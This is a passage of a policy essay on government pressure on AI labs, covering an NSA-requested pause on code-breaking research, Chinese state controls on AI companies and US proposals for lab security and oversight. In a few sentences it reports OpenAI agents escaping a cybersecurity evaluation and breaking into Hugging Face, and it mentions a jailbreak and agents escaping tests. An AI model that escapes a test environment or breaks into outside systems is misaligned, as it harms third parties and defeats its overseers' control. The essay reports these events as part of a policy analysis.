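It's also unclear what a pause covered. Anthropic published its work on post-quantum encryption at the end of November, well into its supposed pause. In December both companies still said they test their models' cryptography skills before release. Neither fact contradicts Reuters, because a lab can publish finished work or test a model without trying to develop a new attack. But a lab could also have defined the forbidden research narrowly and continued the rest. All three labs probably stopped most of their work on new attacks, but only the NSA, if anyone, knows how much continued.

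On December 8 the NSA said in a statement to news organizations that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026) presented this as a response to the stories about the pause. According to Lotz, the agency added that its help ensures American companies' technology "can be developed at full speed with confidence".

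DiMolfetta (2026) points out in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. Its denial and the news reports can therefore both be accurate, since a lab that has stopped this research can still train bigger models as fast as before. But "full speed" would hardly describe cryptography research if Reuters' source is right that the leading American companies are at a virtual standstill in that field.

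### The joint statement and Clayton's reply

OpenAI and Anthropic didn't mention a pause in their joint statement either. They wrote that they had promptly reported the weaknesses and had consulted officials closely on "what to disclose and when". They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and begun strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both companies now plan to move their systems to post-quantum encryption by mid-2027, years earlier than they had planned.

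The companies also objected politely in the statement, citing the prominent cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser for the view that slowing legitimate research won't keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. They added that encryption earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it. This argument was probably aimed at the rules the NSA was still considering, since companies that fully agreed with the agency's request would have had little reason to include it.

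OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more willing to defer to the government. On a podcast that aired the next day, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results. He also called encryption a special case, which leaves OpenAI free to resist similar control over its other research.

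Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, replied to the joint statement the day it came out. He called cooperation between the companies and the government "essential" to commercial leadership and national security. He also wrote that it was critical for the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord".

That accord was voluntary, and Duball describes it as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A company that signed it in September was unlikely to have expected to give up a branch of mathematics. Clayton cited this general promise to be responsible as support for whatever the government and the labs were arranging in private. This resembles the gap in Hart's coal contract, except that neither side could take the other to court over the missing terms.

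### The rules under consideration

The temporary pause may lead to permanent rules. Besides security clearances for sensitive work, the NSA was considering limits on customers' use of AI to look for weaknesses in encryption, and a requirement that labs show it any significant code-breaking result first. It had sent its proposals to the companies, but Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be legally binding, which agency would enforce them or how many companies they would cover.

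The proposed first look raises a conflict of interest, because the NSA both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. If a lab found a flaw in a widely used system, the agency could help repair it or quietly use it against other countries. The agency's public warning in December is evidence that it doesn't care only about spying, because the warning also gave China a reason to upgrade its encryption. But the agency would have a stronger incentive to stay silent about a flaw in a system that only foreigners use.

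Clearances would be especially hard on foreign researchers. According to one of Reuters' sources, some cryptographers from other countries could have their own work classified and lose the right to read it. The labs would have to seek exemptions for them or leave the research to Americans. Officials often require clearances for sensitive government work but have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. Requiring them for this research would be the strictest American limit on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried and largely failed to control the export of strong encryption.

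Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do whatever research Americans can't. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", he told Reuters. Others in the industry agree that controls on research would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

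Soghoian's argument is strong against a permanent ban. Two American labs found weaknesses independently, which suggests that the discoveries didn't depend on one brilliant idea and that other capable labs will make them too. The argument is less convincing against a short pause. A spy agency gains much less from knowing that a weakness exists than from having a finished attack, and a few months' delay would let banks and governments replace some of their encryption. How much the pause helps therefore depends on how quickly everyone else upgrades, and most organizations will take longer than OpenAI and Anthropic.

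One of the sources complained that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months when China might be only 90 days behind. That comparison exaggerates the loss, because the 90 days refers to the overall abilities of AI models and the pause affects only one field of research. The pause may do more harm by reducing the number of people checking the new encryption. The NSA wants everyone to switch to post-quantum systems quickly, and Anthropic's November papers show that AI can find unexpected attacks on the kind of mathematics those systems use. If the pause covers this work, the labs could miss a serious flaw until much of the world has adopted the new systems.

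### Secret reviews and the Hugging Face break-in

The government's private dealings with the labs go beyond encryption. According to VandeHei, the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, although the testing is officially voluntary under the June executive order. He doesn't name the models the administration rejected or pulled back, and writes that it's "not entirely clear" why officials keep this heavier regulation hidden.

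In August the NSA's deputy director, Kosiba, confirmed some of the agency's involvement, describing "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially the companies building frontier models. Defense One (2026) called the remarks one of the clearest public signs that the agency was dealing directly with major developers as it took a central role in evaluating their models. Officials had spent months debating what that role should be. Kosiba was also eager to use the models, so the NSA is evaluating products it wants to use.

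By then the government also had to worry about what AI agents might do during a test. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The incident exposed the same kind of weakness that a foreign spy would look for, though no foreign spies were involved. A government deciding whether to trust OpenAI with a method for breaking encryption would have reason to hesitate.

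Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported that the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures in early August. Lawmakers criticized the administration's approach as "ad-hoc", while technology companies offered ideas that would preserve their federal contracts. The companies had a financial reason to reach an understanding with the White House, and working with it also gave them a chance to shape rules that their smaller competitors might later have to follow.

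The government also made some of its advice public. On October 20 the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center", CISA, a renamed CAISI and others released guidance on preparing for incidents during AI training and evaluation. Such advice leaves a lab free to decide what to do, and outsiders can read and criticize it, which they can't do with a private request to stop research.

The new titles use "super intelligence," President Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*), so they don't mean that officials think AI has surpassed the best humans. On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force and put Clayton in charge, the Washington Examiner reported. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety "almost certainly" influenced the choice, because Clayton oversees the agency. This inference is plausible. Trump could instead have chosen the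 commerce secretary, whose department contains CAISI and controls exports.

Clayton's appointment gives the labs one senior official who can coordinate threat intelligence, testing and policy, which may spare them conflicting orders like those Anthropic received earlier in the year. The appointment also makes it harder for a lab to exploit disagreements between agencies, and it puts AI policy under an official whose agencies keep most of their work secret.

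### Could the labs have refused?

No public evidence shows that the NSA had the legal power to order the pause. It didn't need that power if the labs agreed with the pause or feared what other agencies would do. Anthropic had the most recent reason to fear them, after the export-control order in June.

The labs also had little to gain by refusing. A company can't openly sell a way of breaking the internet's encryption, so the research brings in almost no revenue, and a lab would have faced enormous blame if China had stolen the results. The labs' compliance is therefore weak evidence that the NSA could make them accept something expensive. A request to delay a popular product for three months would be a much better test.

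A lab can also accept a request to stop more easily if its rivals get the same request. If Anthropic alone had stopped, it might have worried that OpenAI would make the next big discovery. By talking to every leading lab, the NSA can reassure each one that the others have stopped too. But the reported pauses began about a month apart, so Anthropic may have stopped before it knew what Google would do. If VandeHei is right that compliance was uncertain, any reassurance was incomplete.

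Officials learned what unreleased models at several companies could do, and could compare the companies' reports to judge whether one of them was holding something back. The labs learned how seriously the government took their results, but they may not know whether the NSA had already discovered some of the same weaknesses. By some accounts, the agency knew in the 1970s about an attack that IBM's designers had to work out for themselves. This time the labs seem more likely to have been ahead, since the NSA reacted so urgently. But the agency might already have known of the weaknesses and been alarmed that others were close to finding them.

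The labs' strongest advantage is that the NSA depends on them to report such discoveries. Amazon's researchers could find a problem with Fable 5 because customers could use it, but hardly anyone outside a lab can test a model before its release. Without the labs' reports, officials probably would not have known about the weaknesses, at least not this soon. If reporting a discovery means losing control of the research, a lab has a reason to look less carefully or report later. A mandatory first look would formally address this, but the government would still need someone inside the lab to notice a missing result.

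### Prudence without outside checks

VandeHei concludes that the government's handling of the encryption problem seems like "smart, proactive thinking", and there is a lot to support this. The labs reported dangerous discoveries before publishing them, and the NSA told the public to upgrade instead of saving the weaknesses for its own use. Officials and companies coordinated a warning despite disagreeing about research. China could have learned which area of mathematics to investigate from a public debate over the pause in October, before anyone had started to upgrade.

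The same secrecy makes it hard to know whether the government used its influence well. The Rupture Brief warns that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult. The group is slightly larger than that, since Cloudflare also received a briefing and British officials confirmed the discovery exists. Still, the people who know can prepare for an attack, or judge how worried to be, much better than everyone else.

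Congress's intelligence committees oversee the NSA, and Senator Warner learned enough to describe the agency's test of Mythos 5 in public. But members who get classified briefings often can't discuss them with outside cryptographers, who would be best able to judge whether a pause makes sense. Other lawmakers learned about the request from the news, about two months after Anthropic reportedly stopped work.

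The NSA's rules might cover only the three leading labs, in which case a smaller company could continue research that the leaders have given up, perhaps with weaker security. If the rules cover everyone, companies that had no part in the talks will have to follow terms that their largest competitors helped write. A researcher who asks for the documents is unlikely to get them, because the 2012 court ruling about Google lets the NSA refuse even to confirm a relationship with a company.

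The natural time for officials to tell the public more is after most important systems have moved to post-quantum encryption. Revealing who asked for the pause, what it covered and which labs complied would then help an attacker very little. The mathematical methods are harder to release because spies will still have years of recorded messages that relied on the old encryption. The NSA could therefore argue for keeping the methods secret well into the 2030s.

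## How China ties its AI companies to the state

Chinese officials can usually do more than ask a company to cooperate, because they can press it through data rules, state contracts, access to computing power, and permission to travel or sell abroad. By contrast, when the NSA wanted American labs to stop a line of research, it had to ask them and may have had no legal power to insist. The Cairo Review calls China's kind of pressure "state steering" and argues that Beijing has little need to seize a lab because it has so many other tools. Seizure would also be risky, since a lab that lost its best researchers or answered mainly to bureaucrats could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power.

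### What the state provides

Computing power is probably the most valuable help Beijing can offer, since American export controls limit which foreign chips Chinese labs can buy. The Cairo Review describes plans for the government to buy and lease computing services while state-owned companies invest in more capacity. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that some local governments had also cut power bills by up to half for large data centers that used Chinese chips.

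That preference for Chinese chips can set labs back. According to the same newspaper, officials encouraged DeepSeek, a lab in Hangzhou, to train its next model on Huawei chips. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and used Huawei's to run the model. DeepSeek could apparently turn down part of an official request, at least when complying would have left China with a worse model.

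The state also offers AI companies money. In January 2025 it launched a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), and several local governments have invested in Z.ai. DeepSeek developed without such help because its founder Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund paid its costs.

Little is publicly known about how Chinese agencies protect labs from foreign spies. They may brief companies and test their networks, as the NSA does, but the known measures mostly restrict the companies and their staff. In the summer of 2026, the Ministry of Commerce held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters story published in The Straits Times, cites one unnamed source who said officials at the meetings discussed making any leak or theft of AI technology an offense under the national security law. An employee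 who leaked a training method could then be prosecuted as well as sued by the company.

### Travel limits, party branches and the duty to cooperate

China has long restricted travel by executives of state-owned companies and by scientists in sensitive fields. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that top AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*, 2026).

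By September, Bloomberg's sources were describing a wider policy under which some executives' spouses and children also needed permission to travel, even for short trips, as summarized in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The policy wasn't a complete ban, and it was unclear whether it covered the families of everyone on the list. It would still discourage defection, because a researcher with a family in China has a strong reason to return.

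National rules that took effect on September 15 gave officials a clearer legal basis for stopping people at the border. Officials can bar citizens who break export or technology-transfer rules from leaving the country if the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, warned that officials can define such offenses vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how broad the power is only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

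The limits on leaving China help employers as well as the state. An engineer who can't easily accept an offer from Meta has less power to demand a raise from DeepSeek. But ambitious young researchers may respond by leaving China before they become important enough to need permission. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) reports that Bloomberg raised this risk.

Chinese companies also have general duties to the state. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, companies must cooperate when the police or state security agencies need data for national security or a criminal investigation. They also need the Chinese government's permission before giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police. There is little public evidence of how agencies use these laws on AI labs,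 but companies would be unlikely to publicize secret demands.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was reportedly checking in September whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had sent their users' prompts to Anthropic's Claude. The evidence is weak because InternetUA took the report from another news site. If the report is accurate, the two companies faced scrutiny from both governments over their use of Claude, since American officials had accused them of distillation.

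The Communist Party's rules call for a party branch in any company with at least three party members, and company law requires the business to provide for the branch's activities. A branch in a private company usually has no formal vote on products, but it can pass on official wishes and report back. There is little public evidence on whether a branch has ever changed a decision at DeepSeek or Moonshot. Small state shareholdings give officials a more definite role. Since 2021, a state-backed investor has held 1 percent of an important Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, with the right to choose one of its three directors. The US government's much larger stake in Intel came without the right to choose a director.

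### Control over sales and model weights

In April 2026 China's state planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up that had moved abroad. China also investigated whether Manus and similar start-ups had broken its export laws. In June it tightened control over foreign deals involving Chinese investors, technology or data. A company whose founders, staff or early research came from China therefore can't easily escape state control by moving its headquarters abroad.

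At the summer meetings, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) discussed restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, and limiting who may fund AI start-ups. The October 16 proposal was milder. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), a joint notice with the science ministry, proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before selling these technologies abroad, licensing them for use there or letting a foreign owner take control of them.

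China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) explained its revision of the country's export control catalogue in an interview with its spokesperson, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). The revision would ban exports of AI technology that writes and mutates malicious code, and would put technology for AI-assisted searches for software vulnerabilities on the restricted list. Foreign customers could still use restricted models through apps and online services, but installing such a model on servers abroad would count as an export. Companies that release technology openly would get a nearly automatic license, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt.

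DeepSeek and MiniMax completed registration within six days, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account linked to the state broadcaster announced the registrations and presented them as official approval for global use (AsiaOne, *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use*, 2026). Z.ai's GLM-5.3 became available to download while China's proposed AI cyber export controls were pending (EconoTimes, *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public*, 2026). So far, Beijing seems more interested in recording what leaves the country than in ending open releases.

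The ministry says it listened to the main companies before publishing its proposal. The companies may have talked officials out of restricting online access, which brings in foreign customers and revenue, or officials may never have seriously intended the tougher version that Reuters' sources described. The ministry can still change the list and require registration in other situations by issuing a notice. A company that builds its business on open releases could then lose easy access to foreign markets.

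### How much room a company has to refuse

Alibaba is the richest of China's AI companies and has the most to lose if officials punish it. In 2020 officials stopped its affiliate Ant Group from going public, shortly after Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had criticized regulators. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for abusing its market power. If Alibaba refused a government request about its Qwen models, officials could investigate its shopping or cloud businesses in response.

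DeepSeek has a smaller business for the state to threaten and has depended less on outside investors. The state also has more to lose by damaging it because it is famous, which may be why DeepSeek could return to Nvidia's chips. But it can't protect its staff from travel limits, and it still needs computing power.

Moonshot, a start-up in Beijing, is probably the most exposed to rules on funding because it has relied on outside investors, including Alibaba. It has also relied on attracting developers abroad. It made the open-weight model that Raschka ranked closest to the American frontier in December, so the Chinese government would lose some AI capability by crippling the company, though DeepSeek, Alibaba and others could make up much of the loss.

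None of the three has publicly defied the government as Anthropic did. A quiet refusal would leave no court record, so outsiders may underestimate how often companies say no.

Claims of closer ties to the military come mainly from American officials. One told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly helping China's military and intelligence services. That November, the Financial Times reported on a White House memo accusing Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that China's AI labs have been deeply involved in its military industry. China's secrecy makes both the accusations and the denials hard to check.

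| In a dispute with the government | Chinese lab | American lab |
|---|---|---|
| Can founders go abroad? | Some need approval | Yes |
| Can key staff leave? | Usually for another Chinese company; some need approval to go abroad | Yes, if they don't take trade secrets |
| Can owners sell to foreigners? | Officials can block or undo the sale | Officials can block it on security grounds |
| Can the company sue? | In principle, but foreign investment security reviews are final | Yes; Anthropic won in one court and lost in another |

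American labs have better alternatives to cooperating with their government than Chinese labs do, mainly because their people can leave and the labs can sue. The two governments differ less in their control over the technology itself. Washington can cut off foreign users too, as it did in June, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could easily move its research to another country. Beijing also has more companies to choose from, so it can more easily replace one that refuses.

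As a group, though, Chinese companies have some power, because Beijing wants them to catch up with American labs. The Cairo Review cites official promises on pay, talent and support for private business as signs that Beijing knows orders alone won't achieve this.

### Does integration in one country provoke it in the other?

A "security dilemma" arises when steps that one country takes to protect itself make another country feel less safe. The Cairo Review describes this happening with AI. Chinese analysts treat the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic as proof that Washington won't let a company's values get in the way of national security. They also point to the Anthropic engineers working inside the NSA. American analysts often assume that China has effectively nationalized its labs.

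The strongest evidence of a reaction concerns Mythos. The commerce ministry met with AI companies in the weeks after the early June reports that the NSA was using the model on Chinese networks. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Washington using the model against China. In October the ministry justified its export proposal partly by noting that other major economies had controls too, although it denied targeting any country.

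Other evidence suggests that the policy is older and has different causes. China has revised its list of controlled technologies several times since 2001, and the travel limits on private AI staff reportedly began in early 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. According to Bloomberg's sources, Beijing feared losing technology and expertise to the United States, and Meta's purchase of Manus increased that fear. American hiring and takeovers therefore explain the travel limits better than the NSA's help for American labs does.

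If Beijing mainly fears hacking and the loss of researchers, Washington could help American labs vet staff and detect intruders without provoking much of a response. Putting a lab's engineers to work on cyber operations against China is more likely to provoke one. But Chinese officials can't easily tell these two kinds of cooperation apart when both are secret.

Each country's security measures can also affect the other's supply of researchers. If American vetting pushes Chinese-born scientists out of frontier labs, some will go home. China's travel limits could then stop them from returning to the United States, even after the American policy ended.

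Companies in both China and the US cite the foreign rival to support their arguments. Zhou Hongyi, whose security company 360 sells to the Chinese government, has said that China needs its own Mythos. OpenAI and Anthropic cited similar national security concerns when they asked Washington for classified threat intelligence. 360 has a commercial interest in describing a threat, but officials reportedly shared Zhou's concern in private.

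American opponents of release controls have pointed to China to argue for fewer conditions, as David Sacks did in June. Chinese companies could privately make a similar case to their own government. The Cairo Review expects Washington's interruption of Fable 5 to make Chinese open-weight models more attractive abroad, and the companies could argue that China would lose this advantage if it imposed strict export rules. No Chinese lab is known to have made this argument to officials, although a lab making it would have asked for the kind of near-automatic licenses that exist for open releases.

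### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

President Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. Their May talks in Beijing produced no signed AI agreement, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. At their September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, says it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

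The White House said the US and China had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", while China's state news agency, Xinhua, announced a dialogue on "artificial intelligence" in *Urgent* (2026). The quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show that the two versions closely match in substance. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

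Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). But Washington had tightened its restrictions on AI technology for China only days before the meeting. Ng (2026) described the disputes over chips and export controls as unresolved in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the day of the meeting, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety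 cooperation* (2026)).

Neither the published September commitments on AI nor the main reported outcomes in November mention model theft, distillation or lab security. The leaders may have raised these subjects privately. The Cairo Review had recommended putting the security of model weights on the agenda, but an agreement would be hard to enforce because a country that steals a model has a strong incentive to hide the theft. The incident channel is better suited to an accident that both governments want to contain, such as an AI agent escaping from a test. American labs still have no promise from Beijing that would reduce their need for the NSA's help.

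## Proposals for government help, from conditional support to a single national project

American labs will probably need help against Chinese spies for years, and much of the debate in Washington is about what the government should get in return. The mildest proposals would give electricity or research support to labs that guard their models well, while the most ambitious would merge the labs into a single national project. The proposals also differ in who can still refuse once the help has started.

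### Help with conditions attached

Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. They address their eight measures to the president, who can direct agencies without waiting for Congress. The drawback for a lab is that the next president can cancel those directions just as quickly.

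If the state is responsible for keeping Chinese spies out, someone has to decide what the company is still responsible for. American nuclear rules require a reactor's owner to be able to fight off armed intruders, but not to design the plant to withstand an attack by a foreign government. SL5 sets no such limit, because it means stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A president who accepted responsibility for stopping those operations would relieve the labs of something they can't do alone, and would also have a better claim to inspect them.

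President Trump had already moved in this direction. In early June 2026, according to Just Security, he issued a memorandum directing the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. The help includes "assisting with personnel vetting". A lab can decline it, since the partnerships are only with willing companies.

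Officials had suggested barring foreign employees of American labs from frontier models, but industry pressure kept the idea out of the June 2 executive order. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed much the same ban on two Anthropic models. A company that keeps a condition out of one program may therefore still face it in another.

The Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) proposes a more explicit trade. The institute, a think tank that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, would give labs privileged access to the electricity grid only if they took verifiable measures against foreign theft. A lab that needs a large new connection would find this hard to refuse, but one with its own generators could ignore it.

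A lab can't move a data center after building it, so how much pressure the government can put on it depends on when officials check. If inspectors visit only once, before the power comes on, the lab has little to fear afterwards. But if officials can revise the terms every year, they can demand more once the lab has built, as the coal mine could with Hart's power plant next door.

The institute would go much further with chips. Large clusters would need a license that authorized servers renew regularly, and the chips would disable themselves if a check failed or if they detected they were outside an approved area. Smuggled chips would then be useless in China. But whoever ran the servers could also stop an American lab's work overnight, and the lab would have to go to court to restart it.

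The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposed in its advice on the White House's AI plan that the government offer labs faster construction in exchange for stronger security (IFP, 2025). Its "Special Compute Zones" could reuse sites such as retired coal plants, and officials would use the Defense Production Act to give these projects priority for gas turbines. The faster construction is meant to make heavy spending on security commercially worthwhile. If SL5 costs about a third of a lab's budget, as Ladish guessed, the time saved would have to be worth a great deal, though the lab would keep the building and turbines even if its relationship with the government later broke down.

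Research may constrain labs less than any other kind of government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national program to work out the hardware, software, staff vetting and buildings that SL5 requires. The government could not take back a finished design for a secure chip, so this help would strengthen the labs' position in later disputes. Officials would gain some influence over which problems the researchers solve first, but little over the labs.

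The main argument for compulsory rules is that a lab can turn down any of these offers, and spies can then concentrate on that lab. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which the company wrote after its agents broke into Hugging Face, proposes that governments require AI developers, companies that host models, and the models' users to secure the systems they control. RAND has studied how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce such standards. A common rule would stop careful labs from falling behind careless ones. Labs could no longer decline, but they would know that their rivals couldn't either.

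### Evaluators inside the labs and a power to block training

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the labs, a limit on AI that improves itself, and a limit on the pace of the whole industry. The law would affect bargaining most by giving the government a formal veto.

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes how the proposed oversight would work. A lab would assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies, or organizations they license, would test the model for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, officials could block the model's release, its use inside the company or the training itself.

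The labs would get little direct help in return. Amodei wants the government to tighten export controls on chips, stop China from using foreign data centers remotely and crack down on distillation. These measures would protect the American lead without putting officials in charge of a lab's defenses. He also wants strong security for model weights and algorithmic secrets.

Under such a law, officials could block a model at almost every stage of its life cycle, and the lab could only contest the decision. Amodei therefore repeats Anthropic's June request for clear procedures, asking for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

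The evaluators would have "roughly employee-like access" to the labs' safety practices. Their effect on bargaining depends on who employs them. If they work for the government, officials will learn about weaknesses that a lab would rather hide during a negotiation. If the lab chooses and pays them, they may hesitate to report bad news. Giving them a fixed term and separate funding would reduce both problems.

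Amodei also suggests a waiting period before a much more capable model may help build its successor. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the length as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic already waits 14 days, and it has moved the training of its next model from November to January, partly to improve the security of its weights. A legal wait of 90 days would delay the United States more than the 30 days of early access in the June order, because it would slow research as well as sales.

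David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gets the rules or the regulator to serve its own interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) gives some support for this suspicion. Karpf points out, in response to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject, that Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every lab has to wait equally long, the leader keeps its lead. A new competitor would also have to pay for assessments and evaluators that Anthropic can already afford.

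The risk threshold for government action could also favor the labs. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft that would let officials block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Anthropic said the jailbreak behind the June order had revealed only minor, known flaws. If that was right, officials probably couldn't have removed Fable 5 under this threshold.

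Still, a company that wanted a regulator it could control would be taking a big risk by asking for one that can stop its training runs. The limits on speed would also mainly affect the leading labs, since smaller labs don't have models capable enough for the limits to apply. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself, and Amodei has since written that no one should trust self-regulation as a complete solution.

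The charge of capture is therefore more convincing about the plan's details than about the plan as a whole. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would give the companies less influence over those details. Government agencies would define hazard levels for AI, as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and publish them within six months. Independent examiners stationed inside the companies would then check the safeguards for each level.

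It's unclear how much support Amodei has. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. Rival labs may want limits, but not the ones Anthropic proposes. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, though Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed.

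### Soft nationalization through existing laws

Officials can gain a good deal of control over a lab without a new law by using their existing powers one at a time as their worries about national security grow. In 2024, policy researchers described this process as soft nationalization and expected it to unfold over several years, with full government ownership as a last resort.

| Legal lever | What officials can do with it | Main limit |
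|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, Title I | Put government orders ahead of other customers' and direct scarce supplies | A company can reject an order for something it doesn't supply |
| Defense Production Act, Title III | Pay for new production through loans and purchases | Congress has to provide the money |
| Defense Production Act, Title VII | Demand information from an industry | It yields information, not control |
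| Export controls | Keep foreigners, including a lab's own staff, away from a model | They don't cover American users |
| Review of foreign investment | Block an investment or set conditions for it | There has to be a foreign investor |
| Contracts and clearances | Require vetting, secure sites and inspections | A lab can give up the government work |
| Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Keep the contents of a patent application secret | A lab can avoid it by not applying for a patent |
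| Buying shares | Obtain votes, a board seat or a veto | The company or its owners have to agree to sell |

The Defense Production Act is the broadest of these laws. It works well for putting a government order for chips ahead of other orders, but it is much less clear that officials can use it to make a lab create a product. When the Pentagon threatened to demand Claude without its restrictions, Anthropic could have answered that it didn't supply such a model. The government could have replied that it was ordering the same model on different terms. No court has settled the question.

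In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden used the act to require companies to report their largest training runs, the results of safety tests, and the measures that protected their model weights. The order gave officials some insight into the labs' security but gave no one the power to make the labs improve it. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

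Officials who wanted to seize a lab outright would face a Supreme Court precedent from 1952. During the Korean War, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Court made him return them because Congress hadn't authorized the seizure. Even if Congress authorized the seizure of a lab, the Constitution would require the government to pay fair compensation, which would be enormous for a frontier lab.

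A "golden share" is a cheaper way to get a veto. In 2025 the government obtained one in U.S. Steel as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the steelmaker. The share lets the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters abroad. A similar share in a lab could let the government block the sale of the company or the transfer of its model weights. Officials had leverage over U.S. Steel because the deal needed their approval, so a lab would be most vulnerable to such a demand while it was seeking a foreign investor.

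The government can overcome some of these levers' limits by combining them. A lab that refuses classified contracts can avoid clearance rules but may still need export licenses. A lab that doesn't apply for patents can avoid secrecy orders, but officials can still press it to vet its researchers. Each measure may look modest, and a lab can challenge each one in court, but Congress never has to vote on whether the government should control the company.

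Full ownership would add little if officials mainly care about hacking, weapons and China. A lab such as Google DeepMind would also be hard to separate from the rest of Google. Skeptics reply that these are obstacles only while officials see AI as an ordinary industry. A president who believed superintelligence was a few months away might find the money and persuade Congress to change the law. The obstacles therefore make a sudden takeover unlikely in normal times, but might not prevent one in a crisis.

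### A single national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected such a crisis. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He imagined the labs and the big cloud companies joining it more or less voluntarily, perhaps through a joint venture or defense contracts, and a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. He thought that start-ups couldn't protect superintelligence from China, and that so much power would be safer under a government chain of command than under a company's management.

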